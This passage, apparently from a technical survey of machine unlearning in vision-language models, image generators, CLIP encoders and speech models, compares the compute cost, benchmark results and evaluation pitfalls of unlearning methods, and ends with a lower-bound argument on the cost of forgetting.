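| Trainable parameters | Number of weights the method can change | The rest of the model, which still has to run |
| Data | Forget and retain examples, and passes over each | Data the developer no longer has |
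| Preparation | Passes to locate neurons or weights, and any reference model | Work done before the timer starts |
| Delay per answer | Extra seconds for each reply | The total over all users |
| Further requests | Time for the next deletion | New tuning and tests of earlier deletions |

A method that is low on one of these measures may not be low on another. The method in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains only the vision part of the model but still uses 47.7 GB of memory. In the same comparison, two methods that train the whole model use 50.1 GB and 68.3 GB. Training only the vision part probably saves so little memory because the error signal has to pass back through the language model to reach it.

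Some developers may not have the data a method needs. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024), which introduces FIUBench, notes that earlier methods assume access to the exact questions and answers used in training, but a company might have kept only the user's details. The paper tests unlearning with descriptions that GPT-4o wrote from such details, and concludes that current methods still need the original question-answer pairs.

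Using retain data also makes training longer. In *MLLMEraser*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared training times on MLLMU-Bench with a 5% forget set. Gradient difference, KL minimization and MMUnlearner, which use the retain set, took about 20 times as long as GA and NPO, which don't. This is probably because they go through examples for all 500 people instead of only the 25 to forget. With a 10% forget set, the factor would be about 10.

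NPO's low figure probably leaves out some preparation, because Ding and colleagues describe the version that compares the model with the retain-only reference, which must be trained first. A developer able to train that reference could deploy it instead of unlearning.

### Retraining as a baseline

The claim that an unlearning method is faster than retraining is weak when nobody would retrain. Suppose retraining a deployed model would take 100,000 accelerator-hours, and two unlearning methods take 2 and 40. Their savings look almost the same, at 99.998% and 99.96%, but the second method uses 20 times as much accelerator time. A developer who would never retrain for Salo alone can compare a method with other options, such as a different unlearning method, a filter on the model's answers, or waiting to process several requests together.

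Retraining in benchmarks can take much less compute than repeating a model's original training. *Knowledge Vector Weakening* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured compute requirements on CLEAR with a 5% forget set, the two-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-2B and one GPU with 96 GB of memory. Its retrained reference trained only LoRA weights on the retained data, which took roughly half an hour according to the paper's chart. MMUnlearner needed more arithmetic per batch than this retraining because it trains the full model and also calculates which weights matter most. It could still need far less compute than repeating the original training of a large model. A method that is faster than the half-hour reference may save only minutes.

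### Including the cost of tuning

Because methods need separate tuning, a fair comparison requires many runs. Chen and colleagues trained 150 configurations to compare ten methods on MLLMU-Bench.

| Methods | Configurations for each |
|---|---|
| GA, MANU | 3 |
| Gradient difference, KL minimization, MMUnlearner, SMFA | 9 |
| NPO, RMU, UNDIAL, MIP-Editor | 27 |

UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the correct answer's score lowered. Each added setting multiplies the number of configurations, so trying three values for each of three settings takes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ runs.

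If every run takes 10 minutes, a search with 27 trials takes 270 minutes, nine times as long as the 30 minutes for a search with 3 trials. In the table, the 27-trial method still takes 10 minutes per run, but each run of the 3-trial method takes longer.

| Minutes per run, 3-trial method | Its whole search | Search with 27 trials | Cheaper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 270 | 3 trials |
| 60 | 180 | 270 | 3 trials |
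| 90 | 270 | 270 | Equal |
| 120 | 360 | 270 | 27 trials |

The order reverses once a run of the 3-trial method takes more than nine times as long as a run of the other.

Retain data could cause such a reversal. Chen and colleagues used a 10% forget set, so suppose a run takes 1 unit of compute without retain data and 10 units with it. The 9 trials of gradient difference then take 90 units. The search gave NPO's retain loss a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, so 18 of its 27 trials used retain data. NPO therefore takes $9 + 18 \times 10 = 189$ units, about twice as many as gradient difference. If none of the NPO trials had used retain data, they would have taken only 27 units.

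Each trial also needs an evaluation. Chen and colleagues chose the version of each method with the highest average of forget quality and model utility. Their utility score includes seven general benchmarks, so choosing among 150 configurations takes at least 1,050 benchmark runs. Let $u$ be the time for one run of the 27-trial method, $v$ the time for one run of the 3-trial method, and $e$ the time to evaluate each result. The searches cost the same when

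$$27(u + e) = 3(v + e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 9u + 8e.$$

If a method with 10-minute runs needs nine times as many trials as a slower method, the slower method takes less total time as long as each of its runs is under 90 minutes, excluding evaluation. If each evaluation takes two hours, that threshold rises to 1,050 minutes (17.5 hours). When evaluation is slow, the number of trials can affect total time more than the speed of unlearning does.

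LoRA reduces the computation each run needs but adds another setting to tune, the rank, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. Kim and colleagues found that after unlearning with gradient difference, accuracy on one set of forget questions was 4% at rank 16, compared with 18% at a lower rank. Trying three ranks for each of 27 configurations would require 81 runs.

Unequal searches can also bias the results, because a method tried 27 times has more chances to score well than one tried 3 times. Researchers can check for this by giving every method the same number of accelerator-hours and comparing the best results.

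### Unlearning without training

Ordinary training runs each example forward through the model to compute an answer, then backward to work out how to change the weights. Knowledge Vector Weakening (KVW) uses only forward passes. Each layer of the language model contains a block that adds up many stored vectors, in amounts that depend on the input. Kim and colleagues measure how strongly each vector contributes to answers about the forget set ($C_f$) and the retain set ($C_r$), and calculate

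$$A = \max\left(0, \log \frac{C_f}{C_r}\right).$$

After each batch of forget examples, the method multiplies the vector by $e^{-\gamma A}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. If a vector contributes four times as much to answers about Salo as to answers about retained people, and $\gamma = 0.02$, each batch shrinks it by about 2.7%. After 100 batches, it would be about 6% of its original size if the ratio stayed the same. A vector that contributes equally to both would not change.

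In the CLEAR cost test, KVW took less time, memory and arithmetic than the five training-based methods. It used about as much memory as ordinary question answering because it stores no gradients. On the first of two test splits, KVW also reduced accuracy on the forget questions from 41% to 0%, matching the retrained reference, and raised accuracy on retained questions from 43% to 48%.

Its results on MLLMU-Bench were less consistent. Kim and colleagues ran these tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B on two 48 GB GPUs. These are ROUGE scores on the first test split.

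| Forget set | Model | Forget | Retain | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.417 |
| 5% | Retrained reference | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.412 |
| 5% | KVW | 0.561 | 0.587 | 0.397 |
| 15% | Original | 0.609 | 0.633 | 0.417 |
| 15% | Retrained reference | 0.502 | 0.610 | 0.424 |
| 15% | NPO | 0.560 | 0.606 | 0.406 |
| 15% | KVW | 0.575 | 0.604 | 0.401 |

With the larger forget set, KVW closed only about a third of the gap to the retrained reference, while NPO closed nearly half. The retain score fell by about 4.5% in both KVW runs. This was close to the 5% limit, because Kim and colleagues had searched for the settings that gave the strongest forgetting while keeping at least 95% of the original retain score.

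KVW also needs a forward pass over the entire retain set before unlearning starts. With a 5% forget set, CLEAR has 190 authors to retain and 10 to forget, so this pass takes about 19 times as much computation as one over the forget set. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so the retain pass is equivalent to about six epochs of gradient ascent on the forget set alone. Starting the timer after the retain pass would therefore understate how long KVW takes. The developer can reuse the measurements from this pass for later requests, but they will describe the model before earlier deletions changed it.

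Methods that avoid training still need tuning. KVW requires choosing three settings: the strength $\gamma$ and the first and last layers to change. Kim and colleagues found that changing the choice of layers affected KVW's results less than changing the balance between forgetting and retention affected those of the training methods.

### Methods that act while the model answers

Like R-MUSE, MLLMEraser leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the model's internal states towards a refusal on questions about the forget set. Ding and colleagues find the direction of this push by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with versions designed to make it comply. They then use internal states from the forget and retain sets to calculate a matrix that applies the push to questions about the forget set and almost no push to questions about the retain set.

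The reported experiments used A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Reported training memory was 86.3 GB for gradient ascent, 101.3 GB for gradient difference, 106.5 GB for KL minimization, 102.6 GB for NPO and 78.5 GB for MMUnlearner. All but MMUnlearner exceed the capacity of one GPU. MLLMEraser is listed at 0 MB, but this figure covers only memory for updating the model's weights. The seven billion weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B alone occupy about 14 GB at 16 bits each. Preparing the shift that MLLMEraser applies to the model's activations also requires gradients to create altered images and forward passes over forget and retain examples.

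MLLMEraser adds about one second per 10 answers. If the GPU handles one question at a time, 36,000 answers add about an hour of GPU time. Suppose another method takes 10 GPU-hours to change the weights and adds no delay. Leaving preparation aside, MLLMEraser uses less total GPU time up to 360,000 answers and more after that. A service with a million answers a day would pass that point within nine hours.

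The forgetting was also weaker on altered questions. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy before and after MLLMEraser with a 5% forget set.

| Model | Forget | Same people, altered questions | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.4% → 11.2% | 40.0% → 25.2% | 45.2% → 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.2% → 19.2% | 68.8% → 38.4% | 66.2% → 65.9% |

On LLaVA, accuracy fell by 31.2 points on the original questions but only 14.8 points on the altered ones. Scores on retained material barely changed, so the developer can withhold many answers reversibly and with little computation, but Salo's information stays in the weights.

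### The next request

A method that needs a long search for settings can still take less total time over many deletion requests. Suppose method A needs 27 trials of 10 minutes and method B needs 3 trials of 30 minutes. The first deletion takes 270 minutes with A and 90 with B. If the same settings work for later requests, each one adds 10 minutes with A and 30 with B. The totals are equal after nine further requests, and A takes less time from then on. If every request needs a new search, B remains faster.

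The number of tests can grow faster than the number of unlearning requests. A developer who handles 100 requests and tests only the latest deletion after each one runs 100 tests. Retesting every earlier deletion as well takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ tests. Some retesting is necessary because earlier deletions can weaken, as ICU-Bench showed. Successive updates can also distort how a model connects images and text. According to *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026), this makes it hard for the model to keep refusing appropriately across tasks. A quick update may create extra work later to repair such damage.

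### A minimum cost report

Computational cost seldom counts towards a method's score. The overall score from Chen and colleagues averages forget quality, model utility and robustness. Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tie for first place at 0.647, although one search covered 9 configurations and the other 27. Cost could help a developer choose between them, but that comparison requires the time for each run as well as the number of configurations.

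Older research is a poor guide to the cost of unlearning in current models. Sarwar and colleagues cite two 2024 works by Cheng and Amiri: MultiDelete, which separates the link between images and text from what a model has learned about each, and MU-Bench, which includes the task of recognising actions in video clips. The unlearning time for a model that labels clips doesn't predict the time for a seven-billion-parameter model that writes full answers.

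A useful cost report for a current method would include at least:

- the type and number of chips, memory per chip, numerical precision and batch size
- accelerator-hours and peak memory for one complete run, including preparation
- the number of trainable parameters, forget examples and retain examples, and the passes over each set
- the number of configurations tried, including failures, and the hours spent training and evaluating them
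- the added delay per answer, with the batch size and answer length
- the time for a second deletion, including any new tuning and repeat tests
- the forgetting, utility and robustness scores of the same run whose cost the paper reports
- the time for one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning with the same model, data and hardware.

Readers can use the fine-tuning time to compare papers that used different chips. Suppose unlearning takes 60 minutes in one paper, on hardware where an ordinary fine-tuning epoch takes 20 minutes, and 30 minutes in another, where an epoch takes 5. The first method takes as long as 3 epochs and the second as long as 6, so the second probably needs more computation even though it finished sooner. The comparison works best when both papers use the same model and dataset, but it is still approximate because the relative speed of two chips depends on the operation.

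## Evaluating image generators and image-text encoders

An evaluator has to judge a text-to-image generator by its pictures. If the generator has learned Henrik Salo's face, a user can type "Henrik Salo tuning a piano" and get a picture of him. An image-text encoder such as CLIP outputs vectors, not text or pictures. It places the vectors of images and captions that belong together close to each other. Image search and many larger models rely on these vectors, so an encoder that places Salo's portrait near his phone number can leak the number to those systems.

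| Dimension | Image generator | Image-text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | How often a detector finds the concept in generated pictures | How closely the deleted images and captions still match |
| Utility | Image quality, match to the prompt, survival of related concepts | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, match of similar pairs that should stay |
| Robustness | Translated, indirect and adversarial prompts, later changes to the weights | Reordered captions, later training |
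| Cost | Time, memory and storage, plus any delay per picture | Number of training pairs processed |

### Detectors and their errors

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a prompt. HUB covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each concept has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote 10,000 of them in English, 5,000 are translations, and 1,000 are adversarial.

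The forgetting score is the share of pictures in which a detector finds the concept. HUB uses a face recogniser for celebrities and a classifier for unsafe content. For characters and styles, it uses a vision-language model to check whether the new picture shows the same concept as three pictures that the original generator produced from the same prompt.

That detector makes mistakes. On labelled test pictures, it recognised a style in 82.5% of the pictures that had it and wrongly reported it in 4.7% of those that didn't. Let $t$ be the first rate, $f$ the second, and $p$ the true share of pictures with the concept. The detector then reports a share

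$$q = pt + (1-p)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

For UCE, the detector found the forgotten style in 36.3% of pictures, which corrects to about 41%. For RECELER, it found the style in 3.8%, fewer than false alarms alone should produce, so the correction formula gives a negative number. The detector's error rates must therefore differ somewhat between the test pictures and RECELER's. Moon and colleagues measured those rates on broad styles such as Impressionism and ukiyo-e, not on the benchmark's ten artists, and even among the broad styles the hit rate ranged from 72.8% to 93.3%. So a score of 3.8% is consistent with no remaining trace of the style, and a difference of two or three points between methods at this level means little.

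Partial resemblance is another source of error. The detector is instructed to answer "idk" when an image only partly resembles the target. If the evaluator counts only "yes" as evidence that the concept remains, a distorted but recognisable Mickey Mouse passes as forgotten, and so does the output of a generator that now produces only blurs.

A generator that never learned about Salo would sometimes draw a bearded man whom the detector mistakes for him, so zero is not the natural target here either. The original generator's score also matters. It produced something unsafe in 33.9% of pictures on I2P, an older set of prompts for unsafe content, compared with 64.7% on HUB's prompts. A low I2P score after unlearning may therefore be due in large part to the prompts.

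### Image quality, prompt match and related concepts

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images, usually real photographs and generated pictures. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of features. With $\mu$ for the average features of a collection and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, which records how they vary together,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

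where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values mean more similar collections. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Averages of 2.0 and 2.5 with deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 give $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$.

FID describes whole collections of pictures, so it can miss a narrow loss. When Moon and colleagues used RECELER to remove Pikachu, the share of pictures in which the detector found Pikachu fell from 85.6% to 0.7%, while FID on 30,000 everyday captions barely changed, from 13.20 to 13.27. But of 40 pictures meant to show bananas, lemons, bunnies or yellow birds, the unlearned generator drew only 5 correctly, compared with 35 for the original.

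HUB tests for this kind of damage by generating ten images for each of the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target. Whether some losses on this test count as damage depends on what the removal request covers. After ESD, UCE, RECELER or MACE removed Mickey Mouse, the generator no longer drew Minnie Mouse at all, but the owner of both characters might want both removed.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (some papers multiply it by 100). For the prompt "Henrik Salo tuning a piano in a red coat", the score should fall a little after successful unlearning, because the man in the picture is no longer Salo. An evaluator can keep this drop out of the results by scoring only prompts that don't mention him.

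For prompts that mention the target, HUB checks whether the image includes the other objects in the prompt. A language model lists these objects, such as a piano or a coat, and a vision-language model looks for each one. The original generator included 56.4% of them. AC raised this to 60.1%, and Moon and colleagues suggest this may be because a generator that leaves out the target has one fewer object to include.

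### Seven methods on HUB

The methods work as follows.

- SLD leaves the weights alone and steers each picture away from a "negative prompt" that names the concept.
- AC trains the generator to draw a substitute, such as a middle-aged man instead of Brad Pitt.
- ESD trains it so that the concept's name pushes the picture away from the concept.
- UCE calculates new weights directly, without training, for the layers that connect words to the picture. The concept's name then has the same effect as an empty prompt.
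- SA trains on substitute pictures and on material to keep, and penalises changes to important weights.
- RECELER trains a small added module with ESD's objective and uses a mask to concentrate its effect on the target.
- MACE locates the parts of a picture that belong to the concept and trains LoRA weights to remove it.

The table gives averages over the four categories. "Related" is the share of pictures generated for related words that show the right thing, and "details" is the share of other objects named in the prompt that appear in the picture.

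| Method | Target found | Translated prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID | Related | Details | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 13.2 | 59.2% | 56.4% | 0 |
| SLD | 22.8% | 8.6% | 19.6% | 16.6 | 50.2% | 56.9% | 0 |
| AC | 30.1% | 19.8% | 28.0% | 14.2 | 52.8% | 60.1% | 37 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 6.9% | 14.8% | 14.5 | 26.0% | 54.8% | 106 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 11.6% | 25.2% | 13.8 | 53.5% | 57.7% | 0.1 |
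| SA | 17.3% | 8.0% | 16.6% | 32.6 | 13.1% | 50.8% | 29,980 |
| RECELER | 8.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 15.2 | 31.6% | 49.7% | 100 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 56.6% | 140 |

RECELER removed the target most effectively under all three kinds of prompt, but it kept the fewest other details and lost almost half of the related concepts. UCE had the best FID of the seven methods, kept the most related concepts and took about six seconds, but it ranked sixth in average target removal. Its removal also varied widely by target. The detector found forgotten celebrities in 0.1% of UCE's pictures but unsafe content in 60.3%, only slightly below the original model's 64.7%. SA took about three weeks of GPU time per concept and damaged image quality the most. SLD's time of zero covers only preparation, not any extra computation for each picture.

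(RECELER's FID may be slightly better than the table suggests. For SpongeBob and Stitch its published values are 26.3 and 25.5, almost exactly SA's values for the same two characters, while its other eight characters lie between 13.3 and 14.5. Somebody may have mixed up the files.)

Moon and colleagues also rank the methods on nine criteria and average the ranks. UCE comes first with 2.8 and RECELER second with 3.3. But six of the nine criteria, including image quality and computing time, favour a generator that changes as little as possible. If the original generator, which has forgotten nothing, were included, it would come second with an average of 3.9, between UCE at 3.2 and RECELER at 4.0.

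### Known styles and objects

Recognising an artist's style is hard even for a specialised classifier. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained one on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It correctly labelled 85.4% of WikiArt's test images, but only 56.7% of images from a generator fine-tuned on WikiArt.

One dataset for evaluating unlearning contains only pictures whose style and object are known. It starts from 20 photographs of each of 20 objects. An online service redrew each photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 pictures. After Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on these, a classifier recognised the style of the images it generated with 98% accuracy.

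The design gives three scores. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated from prompts for the target that the classifier does not assign to the target. When the target is a style, retained accuracy within the domain is measured on the other styles, and retained accuracy across domains is measured on the objects. The selected results below are percentages, except for FID.

| Method | Style: forgotten | Other styles | Objects | Object: forgotten | Other objects | Styles | FID |
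|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182.0 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 |

ESD and UCE forget styles equally well (first column), but ESD keeps twice as much knowledge of objects. ESD does far more damage when it removes an object than when it removes a style. SalUn, which replaces the target with a random other concept, forgets somewhat less but keeps most other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge outside the target's domain is harder to keep than other knowledge within it, which holds in 14 of the 18 comparisons in their full results.

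The classifier must assign every picture one of the known labels, which affects the forgetting score. If it labelled pictures with no recognisable style at random, it would miss the target 59 times in 60, for an unlearning accuracy of 98.3%. With 20 objects, the figure would be 95%. UCE's scores of 98.4% for styles and 94.3% for objects are therefore about the same as the scores expected from unrecognisable pictures. ESD's pictures of forgotten objects often look like waves or foliage, so the classifier labels them "Sea" or "Trees". When the target is "Sea", ESD seems to fail because its formless output still resembles water.

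UCE has the worst FID of the nine methods here, which also conflicts with HUB, where it had the best of seven. FID values aren't comparable between the two benchmarks because they depend on the reference pictures, but the ranking should be more stable than this. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on their own pictures before unlearning. Another may be the list of concepts that UCE is told to preserve. CA, which HUB calls AC, preserves a lot and forgets little in both benchmarks.

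Removing one combination of object and style, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, is much harder than removing a whole object or style. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ESD removed the combination in 91.4% of pictures, but it then drew other objects in that style correctly only 4.9% of the time and the same object in other styles 14.7% of the time. SalUn drew these correctly 62.5% and 70.9% of the time, but removed the combination in only 42.2% of pictures.

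### Indirect prompts and later changes

Translating the prompt can be enough to undo some deletions. After AC removed Taylor Swift using English prompts, the detector found her in 2.1% of pictures from English prompts and 48.9% of those from Portuguese prompts. For Tom Cruise, the figures were 0.5% and 43.8%. The averages in the HUB table don't show these cases because AC did much better with most of the other celebrities.

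Tests with adversarial prompts need the original generator as a control. HUB uses the Ring-A-Bell attack, which searches for a string of words whose CLIP vector is close to the concept's. The original generator drew Buzz Lightyear for 86.9% of ordinary prompts but only 4.2% of adversarial ones, so a low score after unlearning is almost no evidence that the generator has forgotten him. The attack does work for unsafe content, where it raised the original generator's rate from 64.7% to 79.6%. The rate was 78.0% after unlearning with UCE and 38.9% with RECELER.

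Zhang and colleagues used a stronger attack that tailors its prompts to each unlearned generator. Unlearning accuracy fell below 60% for all nine methods, and UCE's fell from over 90% to below 50%. A well-chosen prompt might lead a generator to imitate a style it never learned, so running the same attack on a generator fine-tuned without the target style would show how much of the drop comes from recovering the forgotten style.

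Owners of image generators often fine-tune them on new pictures, so the evaluator should do the same and then count again how often the concept appears, with the controls that apply to relearning in MLLMs. HUB has no such test. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who removed six styles one after another and found that earlier ones partly returned as later deletions changed the weights. UCE's average retained accuracy fell from 81.4% to 29.4% at the second deletion request, so testing only after the first would have missed most of the damage.

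*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer software library that tests twelve methods on nine metrics, including FID, CLIP score and three adversarial attacks. Its public leaderboard compares the methods on one concept, nudity, and the developers plan to add measures of latency and memory use. Like HUB and UnlearnCanvas, the library centres on a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, so none of these rankings is good evidence about current generators.

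### Encoders that match images with text

For *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same 400 million image-caption pairs, with the same random seed. Training takes about 65 hours on 128 H100 GPUs. The "compromised" model was also trained on about 60,000 pairs that link pictures of 774 invented people to their names and private details, such as a phone number, job or blood type. The "clean" model, trained without those pairs, serves as a reference model, which most evaluations of unlearning pre-trained knowledge lack.

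Two holdout sets test how precisely an unlearning method deletes information. For 387 of the people, the method must delete either all of a person's pairs or none, and the people with none to delete form the first holdout set. For the other 387, it must delete half of each person's pairs, and the remaining half form the second holdout set. If Salo were in the second group, the method might have to delete his phone number but not his occupation. The second holdout set would test whether the model retained his occupation, and the first would test whether it retained details about people who had nothing marked for deletion.

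The main forgetting test gives the model a picture and 2,001 captions, one of them correct. The score is one divided by the correct caption's rank, averaged over all pictures. For example, ranks of 1 and 4 on two pictures would give $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. The compromised model scores 0.236 and the clean one 0.001, while a random order would give about 0.004. The clean model probably scores below random because some of the wrong captions are plain descriptions, which fit a face better than a sentence about a phone number.

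This score can't reveal over-forgetting, because even a model that always ranks the correct caption last gets 0.0005. The average cosine similarity of the pairs keeps falling when a method forgets too much, so it can detect the problem. The table gives both measures after each method has processed five times as many pairs as the forget set contains. The last column is accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects.

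| Model or method | Retrieval | Similarity: pairs to forget | Same people, other pairs | Other people | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Clean | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Ideal result | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Generic captions | 0.055 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 54.8% |
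| Similarity minimization | 0.001 | −0.429 | −0.425 | −0.420 | 61.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 63.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 63.8% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 63.4% |

The ideal result combines two models because neither was trained on all the data except the forget set. A true retain-only reference would also have been trained on the holdout pairs.

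Selvas-Sala and colleagues distinguish three ways unlearning can fail. Training on the same pictures with generic captions makes the model forget too little. Shuffling the captions damages its general knowledge. CLIPErase and gradient ascent preserve general knowledge but also erase similar associations that were not targeted for deletion. The researchers link this last failure to similarity below the clean model's 0.142.

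The table suggests that the problem is wider, because for every method the pairs to forget and the holdout pairs have almost the same similarity. The largest difference is 0.009, whereas exact deletion would produce 0.179. VLUnlearn stays above 0.142, yet it moved both the forget pairs and the holdout pairs 62% of the way to the clean model. By this measure, every method weakened the link between faces and private details for everybody instead of singling out the people or facts in the request. Average similarity can fall without changing which caption fits best, though, so the retrieval test should also cover the holdout pairs.

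Applying the unlearning methods to the clean model, which has nothing to forget, gives further evidence of untargeted damage. A safe method should leave this model unchanged. Unlearning with generic captions barely changed the similarity of the sensitive pairs, from 0.142 to 0.147. Gradient ascent lowered it to −0.114, but ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%, so an evaluator who relied on ImageNet would have noticed little damage.

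Ordinary fine-tuning without the pairs to be forgotten still cut the retrieval score from 0.236 to 0.004 after processing as many ordinary pairs as the forget set contains. The compromised model may have memorized the pairs only weakly to begin with, since it picked the right name for only 8.4% of the faces, compared with 1.1% for the clean model. Selvas-Sala and colleagues leave relearning tests to future work.

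### Speech

UnSLU-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests unlearning in spoken language understanding, where a model identifies what a speaker wants. Suppose Salo asks a developer to delete his recordings of "turn on the light". A model retrained without them would probably still understand him, because it would have learned the command from other people's recordings. Its accuracy on his recordings should therefore hardly fall, so evidence of forgetting has to come from elsewhere, such as membership inference. In speaker identification, the expected result depends on which recordings are deleted. *QR-Erase* (2026) tests HuBERT and Qwen3-Omni, fine-tuned to identify speakers, and deletes either randomly chosen recordings or every recording of chosen speakers. After random deletion, a retrained model could still have learned Salo's voice from his remaining recordings, so low accuracy on the deleted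 ones would be over-forgetting. The model should stop recognising him only when all his recordings are deleted.

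## Why the dimensions conflict

A model uses many of the same weights to answer questions about Henrik Salo and about other people. A change strong enough to remove his address can therefore damage other answers, while a weaker change may leave part of the address behind or leave it easy to restore. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, and the rest comes from how current methods work.

### A minimum cost of forgetting

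Chew and colleagues prove that removing pre-trained knowledge has a minimum cost if three assumptions hold. Let $s_{\text{target}}$ and $s_{\text{retain}}$ be scores for the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep, such as the average log-probability of the right answers. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ has dropped by at least $\gamma$. The cost is the resulting fall in $s_{\text{retain}}$. The assumptions are:

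- Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$.
- The original model is already near its best on the retained knowledge, so a small move can raise the retained score by at most about $\varepsilon_0 d$.
- Every move also carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$ on the retained score. This expresses the idea that pre-trained knowledge is entangled.

The required drop must also be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the possible gain, which means $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. The proof then has three steps.

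1. The target score has to drop by $\gamma$ and can drop by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$.
2. A move of distance $d$ gains at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and loses at least $\mu d^2/2$, so it costs at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$.
3. At the distances that forgetting requires, this cost grows with $d$. The shortest permitted move therefore gives the lower bound:

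$$\text{cost} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

In an invented case with $K = 4$, $\mu = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, a required drop of 2 means moving the weights by at least 0.5. At that distance the penalty is 0.1 and the gain is at most 0.025, so the retained score falls by at least 0.075. A required drop of 4 doubles the distance and raises the minimum fall to 0.35. If the scores are average log-probabilities, a drop of 2 makes a typical word of Salo's answers about 7 times less likely and a typical word of the retained answers at least 7% less likely. With a drop of 4, these figures rise to about 55 times and at least 30%.

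Over-forgetting can therefore raise the minimum cost sharply. If a model that never learned about Salo scores 2 below the original, a method that lowers the score by 4 instead of 2 will more than quadruple the minimum cost and produce a model less like the one it should imitate.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on a strong assumption, the quadratic penalty. Under this penalty, every change to the weights does harm, but many networks allow changes that alter no answers, such as doubling the signal into one part of a layer and halving it on the way out. These changes remove nothing about Salo either, so a weaker assumption might be enough for the proof. The important part of the assumption is that no change can remove Salo and leave the retained answers alone.

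The bound also applies only to models near the original in weight space. Retraining from scratch can produce a distant model that never learned the target and performs about as well. In SALMUBench, two CLIP models trained with and without the private pairs differed by half a point on ImageNet. The conflict may therefore come from starting with the existing weights, and not knowing Salo may be compatible with knowing everything else.

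Chew and colleagues show that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing anything the earlier model knew, by subtracting the fine-tuning update to return to that model. In MLLMU-Bench, undoing the fine-tuning would erase knowledge of the 475 retained people as well as the 25 targets, so a developer who wants to keep the retained knowledge needs the retain-only reference.

### How often both kinds of knowledge fall together

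Chew and colleagues also plotted the drop on held-out forget questions against the drop on held-out retain questions for every setting they tried on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many settings lie on the diagonal, where the method damaged retained knowledge as much as the target knowledge. After they searched for the best settings for each method separately, the strongest methods lie well away from the diagonal.

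The table gives the drops for four methods at their chosen settings, in points out of 100, where a negative drop is a gain. The drops come from averaging the six scores that Chew and colleagues report for each model and set.

| Method | LLaVA, forget | LLaVA, retain | Qwen3-VL-8B, forget | Qwen3-VL-8B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| NPO | 16.5 | 12.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
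| RMU | 27.3 | 5.6 | 34.9 | 2.1 |
| Gradient difference | 58.9 | −5.8 | 65.4 | 10.3 |

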